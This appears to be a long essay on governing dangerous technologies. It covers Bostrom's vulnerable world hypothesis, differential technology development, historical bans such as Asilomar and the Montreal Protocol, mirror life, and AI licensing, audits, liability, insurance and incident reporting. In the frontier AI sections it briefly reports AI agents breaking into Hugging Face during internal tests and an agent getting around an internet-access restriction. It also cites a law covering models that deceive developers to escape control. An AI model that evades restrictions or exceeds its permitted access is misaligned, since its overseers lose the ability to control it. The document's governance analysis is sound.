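Delay is most attractive when it slows attackers much more than everyone else. DNA screening comes close to this, because checking a customer can be cheap relative to the order. A study cited by IFP found that an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for one done by a human reviewer, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Export controls on chips are less selective. They slow Chinese medical researchers as well as weapons programmes, and Sastry and colleagues note the concern that they could push China to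 build its own supply chain sooner. A government that used these controls too freely could therefore lose its hold over the chip supply before it most needed it.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, concede that technical advances have already forced them to change their plans and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. They are now also working on live pathogens and on laboratories that do experiments for paying customers, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

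## Deciding which technologies are developed, and in what order

Controls on scarce inputs fail if a dangerous technology needs only common ones. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have removed those materials from the economy. A government could have closed every physics department, but the displaced students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real nuclear bombs need fissile material.

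### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

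- Limited preventive policing: states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve their gravest coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

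A technology could make such a world vulnerable in four ways.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed |
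| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15–20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm set it off | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into another form of matter |

Type 1 depends on both how easily people can cause destruction and how much they can cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a sufficiently deadly pathogen, one successful group could kill billions.

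Experts can miss a hidden danger of type 0. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would produce an explosion of about 6 megatons. It produced 15 megatons, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion did.

### The argument for policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four possible responses: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He argues for the last two mainly by elimination:

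1. Continued technological development may well create one of these vulnerabilities.
2. Stopping all development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, while holding back selected technologies gives only partial or temporary protection.
3. Nobody can change motives so thoroughly that no one wants mass destruction.
4. Secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment would each fail against some technologies.
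5. Stopping lone attackers therefore requires policing that intercepts almost every attempt, and stopping dangerous states, or states that refuse to police, requires an authority that can compel them.
6. Both would take years to build, but a vulnerability could appear within days.
7. There is therefore a reason to start building both before anyone identifies such a technology.

Bostrom leaves the first premise open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against one, because nobody would be left to record a counterexample. The urn metaphor can also mislead, since the danger of a technology depends on what people have already invented. A pathogen that would devastate a world without vaccines might be manageable in a world that could distribute a new vaccine within weeks. If so, changing the order of inventions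 could reduce risk more than the second premise suggests.

The third premise is more secure. Imagine that the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude, on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of such people would then prevent devastation in only a small share of cases:

*log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5%*

Bostrom's own estimate is 5–10%. The fourth premise is true of easy nukes because he designed the example that way. Real weapons of mass destruction have so far needed scarce materials, unusual skill or both, so the premise depends on a kind of technology that nobody has yet seen.

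#### Errors and abuse

To illustrate the fifth premise, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious activity and alert officers, who could question the wearer or send police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Even a very accurate system would make many errors. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the system detected 99.9% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would miss eight attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Civilisation could survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but not if each started a pandemic that killed billions.

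Officials could also abuse the system deliberately. Bostrom accepts that it could help despots suppress rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on others. He adds that stronger control at home might make wars between states worse, as conscription and propaganda did in the past. A world government would have no rival to show that better government was possible, so if extremists captured it, they might keep power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

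Bostrom cites the Cold War in support of the sixth premise, since both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them but achieved only limited disarmament. The example also counts against his conclusion, because if states would not give up weapons that everyone could see were dangerous, they seem unlikely to give up sovereignty over a technology that may not exist. He suggests building a surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off, perhaps with several independent bodies that must all consent to its use. He concedes that this still creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

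#### Security as a project of power

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question whether humanity's survival should be treated as a security goal. Calling something a security matter helps governments justify exceptional measures. A threat is usually specific and can pass, but a risk is only the possibility of future harm, so emergency powers based on risk might never end. Hobson and Corry also fear that a global security elite, working within the existing hierarchy of states, would decide what counts as humanity's interest.

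Their criticism doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary, and they propose no other way to stop an attacker. But part of Bostrom's paper supports their concern. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else.

Bostrom leaves open whether more surveillance or a world government would be desirable overall, and he says almost nothing about the arguments against them. He recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers and closer tracking of biological equipment.

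### Bringing protection forward

Governments can try to change the order in which technologies arrive without watching everyone. Bostrom first proposed this in 2002, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made it into a method for reducing specific risks. Funders and regulators would delay technologies that increase a risk and advance three kinds that reduce it:

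- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
- Defensive technologies limit the harm, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does in place of coal.

Sandbrink and colleagues later renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). The approach requires predicting a technology's effects and influencing its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

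Anders Sandberg discusses the "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless science and technology effectively stop. Even if this is true, the order still matters. In *Differential Technology Development*, he points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Had they done so, they might have prevented the epidemics that killed much of the population of the Americas.

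#### Telling the two kinds apart

Many projects bring forward both a danger and the protection against it. As with DNA screening, the aim is to shorten the time the world is exposed to the danger before the protection is in use. If a project brings the protection forward by *a* years and the danger forward by *b* years, exposure changes by *b − a* years, so the project helps only if *a* is larger than *b*. Both numbers are guesses, but to estimate them, a researcher has to consider who else could use the results and how long the protection would take to reach people.

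Cleaner indoor air is an easy case in biology. Filters and ventilation remove airborne pathogens whether they came from an animal, an accident or an attack, and they barely help an attacker, so *b* is close to zero. The benefit of research into what would make an animal virus spread between people is more doubtful. It might help vaccine designers, but an attacker could use the findings as soon as they appeared, while a vaccine would still need trials and factories. If the research brought a vaccine forward by one year and the ability to start a pandemic forward by three, it would add two years of exposure.

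An AI model that finds security flaws in software is a harder case, because attackers and defenders would use the same tool on the same code. Who gets access first matters more than when someone invents it, since an attacker might exploit a flaw within days, while a hospital could take months to install the repair. If everyone received the model at once, it would probably help attackers first. If its developer gave it to software companies and hospitals several months before everyone else, they could repair many flaws before attackers found them.

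A head start doesn't help with old equipment that nobody updates, and it ends early if someone steals the model or a competitor releases a similar one. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether designers could make technologies that work only when used for defence. A model that searched code only with its owner's permission would come close, if nobody could remove the restriction.

Reordering also can't solve every problem. Bostrom notes that it gives no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

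### Research governance and the dilemma of control

A government that wants to change the order of inventions has to act early, when it knows least. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive.

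Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, thinks Bostrom's argument encourages a false choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above. Training, funding, professional bodies and laboratory culture also steer research, and can do so before there is a product to regulate. In 2020, for example, a leading AI conference began requiring authors to describe the possible social consequences of their work. Many community biology laboratories, where amateurs do experiments, interview new members and expect them to follow a code of ethics, and some also require them to work with others.

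Because of these practices, lone amateurs are less typical than some discussions of risk suggest. The practices protect less well against people who intend harm, since they can avoid laboratories where others would ask questions. Sundaram also acknowledges that doctoral students depend on supervisors who may not share their concerns, and that businesses and armed forces pay for most research.

Sandberg's survey of past bans offers some support for intervening at the research stage. Scientists usually work openly, obey the law and need grants, so bans affect them more than they affect criminals. Decades of drug prohibition, for instance, sharply reduced scientific study of the banned drugs but left production and use widespread.

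Temporary restrictions are one way to cope with Collingridge's dilemma. Scientists can pause the most worrying work while it is still easy to stop, then study the danger and resume if the evidence is reassuring.

### Four attempts at restraint

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when demand is strong, or when many parties have a say. A treaty protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

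#### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments had not harmed anyone, but nobody could rule out a danger. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met for three days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Their recommendations became the basis of US regulation.

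The field was small, and many of its members knew one another and relied on public grants. They also gave up little, because they meant the moratorium to last only until they had agreed on how to continue. Critics point out that the organisers left biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda, and that the scientists may have acted partly to avoid stricter rules from outside. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on laboratory safety, but much weaker evidence about whether they would give up a technology they wanted.

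#### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Companies all over the world made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs entirely, and every UN member state has joined the protocol.

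Substitutes made it possible to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation but supported international limits from 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, helped pay their costs. Scientists could check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

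Many companies switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce those too. For a technology such as frontier AI, nobody has a substitute that gives developers most of the same benefits without the danger.

#### Mirror life since 2024

Many molecules in living things can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might then fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural checks.

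In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* against creating one. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The danger is also uncertain. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, and kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government advisers think its reversed structure might make some kinds of infection harder.

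Concern has since spread beyond the original group. The same report says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences of mirror life could be catastrophic. In July RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating it, and on 28 September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the risks and possible rules. Proposals include refusing to fund work on creating mirror life and screening orders for unusual biological components.

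Refraining from creating mirror life has been easy so far because nobody sells a product that depends on it and creating it would be expensive. Researchers can also keep most of the expected benefits, since individual mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs and can't reproduce. Yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is harder than the near-unanimous opposition suggests. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins could help drug companies but would also bring someone closer to a complete mirror cell. Agreement may weaken as that research becomes more valuable.

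#### Frontier AI in 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The leading companies carried on, but some paused in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around another restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026)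 that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses were possible because each company controlled its own computers and needed nobody's permission. Each had also just seen a specific failure that its engineers could try to fix. For the same reasons, each company could decide when to start again.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing development. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

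Fear of falling behind rivals helps explain the difference. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An evaluator inside a company could confirm that the company had stopped training a model, but could not make its rivals stop too.

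## Licences, audits, liability and insurance

An outside evaluator can report that a company has broken its promises, but someone also needs the power to act on the report. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally loss of the licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

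Few companies ever face the most severe sanctions, but a manager who knows that the regulator could close the business has good reason to fix a fault after the first letter. Starting with persuasion also saves inspectors' time and avoids antagonising companies that would have complied anyway.

The enforcement pyramid works only if the regulator can detect breaches, deals with the same companies repeatedly and is willing to use its strongest powers. The regulator also needs time to escalate, which it may not have if the first serious failure could kill millions. For activities that dangerous, a regulator should require companies to get permission in advance and keep persuasion for smaller faults.

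### Frontier AI in December 2026

Governments have built most of the lower levels of the pyramid for frontier AI, but few of the upper ones.

| Level | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Company safety frameworks and the White House Accord | A penalty for dropping a promise |
| Legal duties | California since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027; the EU since August 2025 | In the US states, a regulator's approval of each company's framework |
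| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois; in the EU, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | US penalties large enough to worry the biggest developers |
| Suspension | Since August 2026 the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | A similar power in the United States |
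| Licence | Nothing | A permit that a government could refuse or revoke |

#### Promises

A company safety framework sets out how a developer will identify catastrophic risks, test for them, reduce them and make sure staff follow the plan. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes judging a framework by whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. It also warns of "safety washing", in which a company claims its framework is better than it is.

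Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and removed the framework's unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026. No outsider could block the change or penalise the company for it. Defenders of the change can argue that a promise a company would break under competition is worth little, so a weaker but honest one is better. If they are right, the original pledge protected the public less than it seemed to.

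On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems;
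- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An executive order in June had already created a government review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the review is also voluntary.

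#### State laws

California, New York and Illinois go further by making large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents. Illinois has the most demanding law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits, and that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no protection for whistleblowers. The Illinois law passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

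The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. From January 2027, they can't develop, deploy or operate such a model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the Act doesn't let officials refuse it on safety grounds. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid fees.

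From 2028 each company must follow its own framework and hire an auditor to check that it does. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but doesn't approve the framework beforehand. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a stronger version, "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and a regulator must approve them before enforcing them. Without an approval requirement, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible. The law would also have allowed Anthropic's February change, as long as the company published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

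#### Who pays the auditor

The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

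The experiment is strong evidence for changing who hires the auditor, although a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee the auditing organisations. Developers would still hire them, so the bill would solve only part of the problem.

#### Penalties and powers to stop a model

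Illinois could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion at most $3 million for a repeat violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could owe $600 million. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

These powers largely depend on the model being on the EU market. They would have been of limited use in July 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's internal tests. Illinois law covers internal use better. Companies must normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but state officials can't order a company to stop.

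Congress may soon require audits or stop states from requiring them. Tam, in *United States*, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress include independent audits or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. One of the leading bills, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reports. Its original version could have cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one took place. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

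### Licences for reactors and laboratories

Operators of commercial reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The burden of proof is on the applicant, who has to show that the plant is safe. The first licence lasts up to 40 years. The NRC has inspectors at every site and sorts plants into five groups by performance. Plants in the best group get routine inspections, and those in the worst are not allowed to operate.

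The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut unsafe plants, but it has not always acted promptly. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and kept it closed for two years. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but the NRC let the owner keep it running until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through about 15 cm of steel, leaving less than 1 cm of lining to contain the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

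Collingridge's dilemma suggests that a regulator would find it easier to refuse permission to release an AI model than to withdraw that permission once hospitals and banks depended on the model.

Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it holds any listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks the staff who will have access. Inspectors can suspend a registration. In July 2019 they suspended that of the army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems with decontaminating waste water. But laboratories working with unlisted pathogens may not need to register.

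The choice of licensing body also matters. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Britain, probably through leaking drains. The site housed a government-backed institute and a vaccine company. The agriculture ministry licensed the site but was also one of the institute's main customers. After a review, the government moved the inspections to its workplace safety regulator.

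In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that the most capable AI models should require licences. Nuclear reactor licensing would be hard to copy, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor core would melt, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a core melting is about once in 10,000 years of operation. Laboratory rules are a better guide, because officials approve the people, the building and the materials without having to predict the result of each experiment. An AI regulator could similarly license a developer's security, its monitoring of internal tests and its ability to stop those tests.

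Critics object that licences protect established companies from new competitors. This is a real drawback, and large developers may support licensing for that reason. A threshold that exempts small developers would reduce the problem, at least until small developers can build models as dangerous as those of large developers.

### Why liability covers so little of a catastrophe

Courts mostly act after harm has happened. Victims usually have to prove negligence, but under strict liability they only have to show that a dangerous activity or defective product caused the harm. Either rule gives a company a reason to work out its own precautions, which is useful when its engineers know more than any regulator.

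But the company can't lose more than it has. If *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster, *L* the loss and *A* the company's assets, then:

*company's expected cost = p × the smaller of L and A*

Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company's is only $50 million because it can lose no more than its assets. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save society an expected $500 million a year but the company only $25 million, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

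Liability can fail even when there is money to pay victims. Investigators may never find out where a pandemic began, and there might be no courts after a nuclear war. The new state AI laws add little to liability because Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini. Victims can still sue under ordinary injury law, and since January 2026 California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the EU, updated rules on strict liability for defective products cover software, including AI, from 9 December 2026.

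The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and transparency report. In the example above, this protection would remove even the 5%.

### Insurance, pools and prices

A government can require companies to buy insurance. The insurer then has its own money at risk, so it may inspect the company and charge more for dangerous conduct. Insurers have done this since the 19th century. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sold insurance together with regular inspections.

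Hartford had plenty of data from those explosions, but no insurer has data on AI catastrophes. Insurers also can't cover losses on that scale. In 2024 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital, less than the loss in the example. If the law required the company to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. The company would then face $150 million a year, or 15% of the expected loss, which is three times as much as before but still far too little.

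#### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has run a pooled fund for nuclear accidents since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the limit. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is more than ten times the American pool.

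Critics call the cap on reactor owners' liability a subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Estimates of its value range from about $600,000 per reactor per year (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) to $22 million (a 1990 academic study). Supporters reply that nobody would have built reactors without the cap and that victims get money quickly from a known source. Removing the cap also wouldn't ensure that owners could pay. Japan has no cap, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay for the Fukushima accident and the government had to rescue it.

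Pooling liability also changes how nuclear plant owners behave, since each may have to pay for another's mistake. In 1979 the US industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants and compare their performance. Its criticism of management at the Peach Bottom plant helped force out the owner's chief executive.

A pool for AI companies would give rivals a similar reason to watch each other. If five competitors each pledged $10 billion, victims in the example could receive $100 billion instead of $50 billion. But the company that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $50 billion, so the extra safety would have to come from pressure by the other five, and they would need access to its secrets to apply that pressure.

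#### Charging for risk in advance

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed that funders of risky biological research estimate the expected harm of each project and add it to the project's price. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for example, the charge would be $10 million. A funder would go ahead only if the research seemed worth the charge plus its ordinary cost, and would have a reason to look for safer methods. Because funders would pay before any accident, the charge could reflect the whole loss, not just what a laboratory could pay afterwards.

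Charging laboratories for the risk of causing a pandemic is difficult because experts disagree about the probability. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of research on highly transmissible flu viruses in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had done some of this research, calculated that a laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. A charge based on the first estimate would make almost any such project unaffordable, while a charge based on the second would be practically nothing.

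Farquhar and colleagues reply persuasively that a funder who approves a project without pricing its risk has still judged that risk, but has hidden the judgement. That is a reason to publish estimates and have independent experts make them. The estimates would still be uncertain, and a precise-looking charge could make a dangerous project seem more respectable than it deserves.

#### Damages for near misses

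Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have courts act before the catastrophe. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk that the company had taken. To make the company face the whole risk, each award would have to be:

*punitive damages = U ÷ q*

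Here *U* is the expected yearly harm that the company could not pay for, and *q* is the yearly probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. In the earlier example, *U* is $950 million. If *q* is 10%, the award should be $9.5 billion, which the company could pay. If *q* is only 1%, the award should be $95 billion, nearly twice the company's assets. The method can therefore cover the full risk only if such near misses happen at least once every 50 years or so, and it does not help with dangers that produce no near misses.

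American courts might also refuse to make such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and a $9.5 billion award for a $10 million injury would be 950 times the compensation. Legislators could authorise larger awards, though judges might still limit them. Weil's proposal also gives companies a strong reason to hide near misses, the events that other developers most need to hear about.

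### Reporting incidents

Aviation regulators encouraged people to report safety problems by protecting those who did. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

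In 1976 the United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. NASA can't punish anyone, and the aviation regulator agrees not to fine or suspend people for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have filed more than two million reports.

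Flying has become much safer since then, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. The system works partly because near misses are common and airlines fly similar aircraft. Pilots also have an unusually good reason to cooperate because their own lives are at risk.

AI developers have similar models and make similar mistakes, so they could learn from each other's incidents as airlines do. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Most of the Act's definition requires death, injury or a disaster that has already occurred. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents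 that broke into Hugging Face might qualify, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute that. The state will publish its first anonymous summary of incidents by January 2029, two years after reporting starts, which is far too slow by airline standards.

Other countries have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting.

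This kind of reporting should be compatible with liability. An engineer who reports a near miss could have full protection, while the company remained liable for any harm and paid an extra penalty for incidents it concealed. Concealment would then cost the company more than disclosure. Weil's punitive damages would have to be lower for companies that reported promptly, because otherwise they would discourage disclosure.

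### A crime of endangering humanity

Organisations pay fines and damages, but their leaders may keep their salaries and their freedom. In *Endangering humanity* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2017), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a new international crime called postericide. A person would commit it through systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Prosecutors could act before any disaster happened, because the crime lies in creating the danger.

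The proposal fills a gap, since genocide and crimes against humanity concern attacks on particular groups or populations. It would also let a court try a minister or chief executive whose conduct was legal at home. But recklessness would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would need to show that the accused knew of an unjustified risk, and experts disagree about nearly all the relevant probabilities. Leaders might respond by avoiding written risk assessments.

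The crime McKinnon proposes would do little to deter the leaders of major powers that stay outside the court. It might do more to deter executives, scientists and officials who travel and have careers to protect, and it could give them a reason to refuse an order.

### Which instruments transfer

| Instrument | Nuclear technology | Engineered pathogens | Frontier AI | Climate engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
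| Licence | Yes for power plants; no for arsenals, because no authority can license a state's weapons | Yes, if it covers private laboratories and unlisted pathogens | Partly: officials could license developers but can't yet measure a model's safety | Partly: a government could license companies but not other governments |
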